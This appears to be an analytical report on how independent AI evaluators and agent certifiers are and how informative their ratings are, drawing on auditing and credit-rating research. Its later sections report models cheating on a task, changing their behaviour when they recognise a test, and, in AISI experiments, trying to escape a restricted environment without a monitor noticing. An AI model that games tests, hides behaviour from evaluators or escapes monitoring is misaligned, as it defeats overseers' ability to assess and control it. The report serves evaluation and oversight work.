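OpenAI's arrangement began in November with four evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the general terms, which differ in detail between evaluators. The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays.

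| Evaluator | What it publishes | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can reveal about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its own risk assessments, without a veto | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts and whether the findings depend on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |
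| Transluce at OpenAI | One report, over which it has editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the limits affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| METR at OpenAI | Work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information, under the general terms | Not yet public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information, under the general terms | Not yet public |

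The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most restrictive condition in the table. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce's staff will examine at least one such model, so they could find a serious fault in it and be unable to tell the public. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in the final report.

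OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution for a company with valuable secrets, but it would be a problem if OpenAI used it to exclude someone who had criticised the company. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a client can also object to an auditor, but the certifier decides whether the objection is justified.

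Another point of dispute is whether a rater may publish what employees tell it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, prevent it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

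Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to extend the arrangement. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

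Goodfire's independence is less clear than the others'. It studies how AI models work internally, and the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The chance of another offer gives an evaluator a bigger financial reason to please the company it assesses than any audit fee would.

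Agent vendors have more control over certificates than either AI company has over METR, because a vendor that fails an AIUC-1 assessment can withhold the whole result rather than just redact parts of it. If certifiers could publish every refusal, as METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion, a vendor that passed on its third attempt could not hide the first two. Some vendors would probably avoid such a certifier, so the rule would work best if all certifiers adopted it together.

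### Does public inspection improve audits?

The best evidence on supervising auditors comes from American accounting. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted auditors' consulting and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, firms that audited public companies reviewed one another, as firms that issue SOC 2 reports still do. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Public companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, so an audit firm cannot choose its inspector or stop paying one it dislikes.

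Some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used this to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing their earnings.

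We would expect these differences if the prospect of inspection made auditors more careful. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how readily courts punish a poor audit, so the comparison is strong but isolates the effect of inspection less well than the experiment in Gujarat.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the inspection system covered their auditors, which suggests that investors noticed the change. Inspections reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year, so market-wide changes cannot easily explain the result.

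Inspection also seems to have driven out weak firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the Act. Those that left had done lower-quality work on average, and their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor. Some of those warnings may reflect a new auditor's caution about an unfamiliar client. If a similar system for agent certificates drove out small auditors, vendors would have fewer lenient firms to choose from, but a young market might also lose new firms with good technical skills.

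Inspectors also have to act on what they find, which regulators were slow to do with BF Borgers. An accreditor for agent certificates would have to be willing to withdraw accreditation from one of the few firms in the market, and the fewer there are, the more disruptive that would be.

Another rule with some support is to require a personal signature. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings. An agent certifier could name the person responsible for each certificate at almost no cost.

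Evidence also supports cooling-off periods. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who left to work for a company they had rated. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, but did not do so for other companies they covered. The study does not show how long a cooling-off period should be, and the two years in the ISO standards are a convention.

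### Does legal liability make raters more accurate?

Lawsuits may not help keep raters independent, even if inspection does. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and exposed the agencies to more penalties. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examined corporate bond ratings before and after the act.

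Ratings became lower but not more accurate. The agencies gave more low ratings to companies that did not default, and bond and share prices reacted less to their downgrades. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. By Becker and Milbourn's argument, Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect in those industries. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves.

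The Act also changed the agencies' supervision and disclosure rules, so the study cannot isolate the effect of liability. It covers corporate bonds, whose ratings had been mildly inflated. Greater liability might have helped more with mortgage securities, whose ratings had been severely inflated. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that more liability improves ratings.

Suppose a certifier tests 100 agents. Seventy are clearly sound, and each of the other 30 has unclear results and a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The certifier earns $50,000 per certificate and pays $200,000 in compensation for each flawed agent it certifies. Certifying an unclear agent then costs it $20,000 on average, less than the fee, so it passes all 30, of which about three are flawed.

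If the law raises the compensation to $2 million, the average cost is $200,000 per agent and the certifier refuses all 30. Buyers avoid the three flawed agents, but the 27 sound ones also go without a certificate. That could be worthwhile for agents that control medical equipment but not for agents that book meeting rooms. The certifier could do better with further tests, but only if they cost less than the fee and distinguish the sound agents from the flawed ones.

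Raters may also respond to liability by withdrawing. When Dodd-Frank made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in bond prospectuses, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to leave them out. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditors, which are usually much smaller than the companies they audit, might similarly decline to audit the riskiest systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice, as long as somebody remains liable for the harm.

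Narrower liability, like the kind French courts applied to PIP's certifier, could avoid much of this. A certifier that is liable only for skipping a necessary check can protect itself by doing the check, so it has no need to refuse sound agents.

### Which rules do agent certificates already meet?

| Rule | What supports it | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001, accredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consulting for clients | Higher ratings for consulting clients in India, though evidence from accounting is mixed | AIUC helps vendors close gaps | Yes |
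| Different people test and decide | Custom and common sense | Partly: outside auditors review the evidence, but AIUC both tests and decides | Yes |
| Fee independent of the result | Gujarat, as one part of a larger reform | Unclear, and insurance income needs a pass | Mostly, though later yearly audits need a pass |
| Outside inspection of the rater | Studies of American auditors | No body above AIUC | An accreditor, which repeats few tests |
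| Cooling-off periods | Credit analysts who changed jobs | Not public | Yes, normally two years |
| Limit on income from one client | Custom in auditing | Not public | No fixed limit |
| Publication of refusals | Little direct evidence | No | No |

The rules about consulting and inspection have the most evidence behind them, and AIUC-1 does not fully meet either. Under ISO/IEC 17065, AIUC probably could not add safeguards to a vendor's agent and then certify that agent. Following this rule would remove the clearest case of a rater reviewing its own work, though small vendors would lose AIUC's help.

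To fully meet the rule on separate decisions, AIUC would need to give the decision to staff who had not tested the agent, had not advised its vendor, and would earn nothing extra from an insurance sale.

Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification meets more of these rules, but it covers the vendor's procedures, not the agent's behaviour. Buyers can currently choose a certifier with stronger independence rules that never attacks the agent, or one with weaker rules that attacks it thousands of times. The ISO/IEC 17065 standard does not prevent a certifier from combining strong independence rules with attack testing. AIUC could apply for accreditation under it if it gave up its advisory work and let an outside body see its test results.

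## How can a buyer tell whether a rating is informative?

A rating is informative if it should change what the buyer believes about the agent. For a pass/fail certificate, that depends on how much more often sound agents pass than flawed ones. A rater could follow every independence rule and still issue an uninformative certificate if its test is so easy that flawed agents pass almost as often as sound ones.

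### How much should a pass change a buyer's mind?

Suppose 20 of every 100 agents have a serious flaw, and that sound agents pass a certifier's test 90% of the time while flawed ones pass 30% of the time. Then 72 sound agents and 6 flawed ones get a certificate. A certified agent has a 6 in 78 chance of being flawed, or 7.7%, compared with 20% for an agent the buyer knows nothing about.

If flawed agents passed an easier test 85% of the time, 17 of the 89 certified agents would be flawed, or 19%. The certificate would be nearly worthless, even though the certifier refused 11 applicants.

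The likelihood ratio is the pass rate of sound agents divided by that of flawed agents. A ratio of 1 means a pass carries no information. The table also shows the certificate's value to a buyer who would lose $500,000 by installing a flawed agent.

| Flawed agents that pass | Likelihood ratio | Certified agents that are flawed | Average loss avoided by choosing a certified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
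| 10% | 9 | 2.7% | $86,500 |
| 30% | 3 | 7.7% | $61,500 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14.3% | $28,600 |
| 85% | 1.06 | 19.1% | $4,500 |

Buyers don't know these pass rates, but a certifier's overall failure rate would limit their possible values. If 20 of 100 applicants are flawed and the certifier refuses only one, at least 19 of the 99 certified agents are flawed. Buyers can learn less from a high failure rate, because a certifier that refused 22 applicants at random would still, on average, leave 20% of its certified agents flawed.

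A certifier that made vendors fix their agents' faults before certification could pass every agent and still issue informative certificates. Buyers could recognise such a certifier if it published each agent's results before and after the repairs.

Dividing agents into sound and flawed also oversimplifies. In a 2025 contest described in The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, a single attack worked 58% of the time against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and attacks that worked on one model usually worked on others. Newer models may do better, but a certifier will probably have to tolerate some successful attacks, so a buyer needs to know how many.

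### What do raters publish?

| Evidence | What it would show a buyer | Who publishes it for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and withdrawals | How many flawed agents the test could have removed | Apparently nobody |
| Scope | Whether the certificate covers the version and tools on sale | Mostly nobody, though buyers can ask for the audit report |
| Test methods | Which kinds of failure the rater looked for | AIUC publishes its controls, and some scorers publish their formulas |
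| Test and retest results | How often attacks worked, and whether the agent has got worse | Vendors receive them and decide what to share |
| Incidents | Whether certified agents fail less often than others | Apparently nobody |
| Insurance claims | How much the failures cost | Apparently nobody, and insurers hold the data |

Vendors tend to publish the size of a test rather than its result. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, writes that the company's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category, according to Limebear, who does not give them.

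The number of tests shows only how precise the result could be. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly across categories, each category had about 417. An agent that passed all 417 could still fail up to 0.7% of similar cases (at 95% confidence). A vendor could advertise the same number of tests for an agent that failed 40 of them, or almost 10%.

The public registry of AIUC-1 certificates contains even less information. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June 2026 that certified companies could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in STAR, its registry of cloud and AI providers. *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the entry for a company that sells customer-service agents, gives the version of the standard and the date 22 July 2025, but not the agent's tools or model, the latest retest or an expiry date. AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, so a buyer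 who reads the entry after July 2026 has to ask Ada whether its certificate is still valid.

Buyers can ask the vendor for the missing details. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a certificate with a scope as vague as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

Buyers should also ask which platform an agent runs on. Limebear says companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. Reusing tested safeguards makes sense, but a fault in the platform could affect every agent built on it, so ten certificates for agents on one platform are much weaker evidence than ten for agents built separately.

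Insurance claims would be hard to use even if insurers published them. Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies not designed for them, according to an industry report cited in Recamara (2026), *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*. An insurer may record a leak caused by an agent as an ordinary cyber claim, without noting whether the agent had a certificate. Another report, partly written by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, calls the risks of agents "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry see such warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

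### Grading raters by what happens later

Outsiders can check credit ratings because defaults are usually public. They take every company that had a certain grade on a certain date and count how many defaulted over the next one, three or ten years. American rules require registered agencies to publish these figures. Researchers can check whether companies with lower grades default more often, as Becker and Milbourn did, and whether an A from one agency is as safe as an A from another. The count has to include companies whose ratings the agency withdrew. Otherwise an agency could improve its record by dropping weak companies shortly before they default.

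An equivalent for agents would need a definition of a serious incident, such as any leak of personal data or any unauthorised payment above $10,000. Vendors and buyers would have to report these incidents, because many would otherwise not disclose them. The rater would need to publish every certificate it had issued, including lapsed ones, and the agent version each one covered. Researchers would also need to know how much each agent was used and have a comparison group of similar uncertified agents.

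HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, already publishes part of this for its own field. Its *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) reports that 99.41% of certified environments had no breach, up from 99.36%, so about 0.6% had a breach each year. For comparison, an infographic from HITRUST (2026) cites a survey by the insurer Munich Re in which more than 40% of organisations reported a breach.

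This comparison is weak evidence of the certificate's value. HITRUST counts breaches in certified environments, which may be only part of a company, while the survey covers whole organisations. A company with ten systems, each with a 0.6% chance of a breach every year, would have a 38% chance of at least one breach within eight years. Companies that seek certification may also already be more careful. Still, HITRUST has published a figure that outsiders can challenge, and no certifier of AI agents appears to have done the same.

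Agent certifiers may have too few customers for a convincing comparison of certified and uncertified agents. Suppose certification halved the rate of serious incidents from 10% to 5% a year. A study would need about 430 certified agents and 430 similar uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 of each.

Testing the certifier directly would be faster. A buyers' group could plant serious faults in ten agents and submit them for certification. The chance that eight or more would pass is less than 0.2% if the certifier passes 30% of flawed agents, and 82% if it passes 85% of them. At $50,000 per certificate, the test would cost a group of 250 members $2,000 each. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office submitted 20 bogus products to Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label. Fifteen of them, including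 a petrol-powered alarm clock, received the label.

### Agents change after the test

Even an informative certificate loses value as the agent changes. Suppose that each month 2% of sound agents develop a serious flaw, perhaps through a new model or tool, and that nobody repairs them. In the first example, 7.7% of certified agents were flawed on the day of the test. After three months the figure would be 13%, and after a year 28%. Among agents that had never taken the test, it would rise from 20% to 37% over the same year, so the old certificate would still be informative, but much less than buyers might assume.

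A retest after three months, with the same pass rates but fresh attacks, would reduce the share of flawed agents from 13% to about 5%. The attacks need to be fresh because an agent that passed the first set by luck may pass it again. Mindgard says AIUC updates its attack scenarios every quarter.

Behaviour can change a lot even between minor versions of a model. In an experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by peralice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable worked on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Version 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%, so a certificate based on tests of 5.1 would not have described 5.2. The results come from a single artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

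### Agents that recognise a test

A test cannot show how an agent will normally behave if the agent notices the test and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

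An agent that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

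The Fable experiment seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. When the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two results may be consistent. A rater whose tests were equally easy to recognise would have reported that cheating fell by 46 percentage points between the two versions, from 53% to 7%, twice the 23-point fall without the line.

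Recognising a test can therefore make an agent's rating too high or too low. If half of all flawed agents recognised a test and behaved as well as sound ones, flawed agents would pass 60% of the time instead of 30%, and 14% of certified agents would be flawed. If sound agents misunderstood the test and passed only 70% of the time, 30% of them would be wrongly denied a certificate.

An agent can recognise an honest, independent rater's test just as easily. Raters can make their tests more realistic or run them unannounced on agents in live use. They can also compare test results with records of real work, as OpenAI has begun to do. A buyer that already uses an agent could make the same comparison with its own logs, and would learn how the agent behaves with the buyer's tools and customers.

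### Scores that anyone can recompute

Some scorers try to earn trust by publishing everything needed to calculate a score. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* describes a draft method in which 17 "adapters" convert different kinds of evidence into values from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average of the values from the adapters that apply.

In HOL's example, an agent scores 99.7 for availability, 73.1 for reputation, 92.3 for the quality of its outputs, 85 for how many outputs someone checked, and 86 for arithmetic. Arithmetic has half the weight of the others, so the overall score is:

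(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) ÷ 4.5 = 87.4

Anyone can check this calculation, so a rater could not secretly add points for a paying customer. But the choice of evidence can still make the score uninformative. By default, Chatbot Arena win rates have a weight of 6, the model's number of parameters has a weight of 2, and checks on the agent's actual outputs have a weight of 1.

Suppose the agent in the example runs on a popular model with an Arena value of 95, which raises its overall score to 91.7. If its output quality then fell from 92.3 to 40, its overall score would still be 86.7, almost the same as in HOL's example.

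A published formula also shows vendors the easiest way to improve their scores. They could raise them by switching to a larger model or collecting more GitHub stars, without making the agent any safer. The formula leaves out some kinds of evidence, such as a leaderboard rank, when they are missing. If it treats Arena results this way, a model with an Arena value of 60 would lower the agent's score from 87.4 to 71.7, and the vendor would do better with a model that Arena had never ranked.

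Government testers face the same tension between openness and gaming. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions among testers from nine countries and the European Union. They agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but have not agreed on how much information to share. They also have no settled method for testing whole AI systems, such as agents, rather than just models.

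A rater could publish its scoring rules and overall results but keep its current test cases secret until it replaces them. Before testing, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the secret cases, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Once the rater released the cases, outsiders could confirm that every vendor had faced the same ones. This would not show that the cases were difficult, so an outside inspector would still need to examine them.

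### Signed records of what an agent ran

Digital fingerprints could also show whether a vendor has changed its agent since the test. The security company OPAQUE developed TRACE, an open standard for signed records of an agent's activity, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August, according to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026).

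TRACE relies on security features built into processors, which take a fingerprint of the software being loaded and sign it with a key that the vendor cannot copy. It combines the signed fingerprint with a record of the policies, types of data and tools that the agent used. If a certificate listed the fingerprint of the tested version, a buyer's software could compare it every day with the fingerprint of the running version and raise an alarm when they differed. An injured buyer could also prove that it had used the certified version, which thousands of claimants in the PIP case could not do.

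If an agent sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, signed records from the vendor's processor cannot verify the model that answers, so the other company would have to supply signed records too. A matching fingerprint shows only that the software is the same, not that it is safe. OPAQUE sells the technology that TRACE depends on, and AMD and Intel sell the processors, so all three would gain if raters required TRACE.

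Someone also has to notice the harmful actions in an accurate record. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, a monitoring program checked Claude Mythos 5.2's actions but not its reasoning while the model tried to escape from a restricted environment. In the environment with the weakest protection, 45% of its attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.
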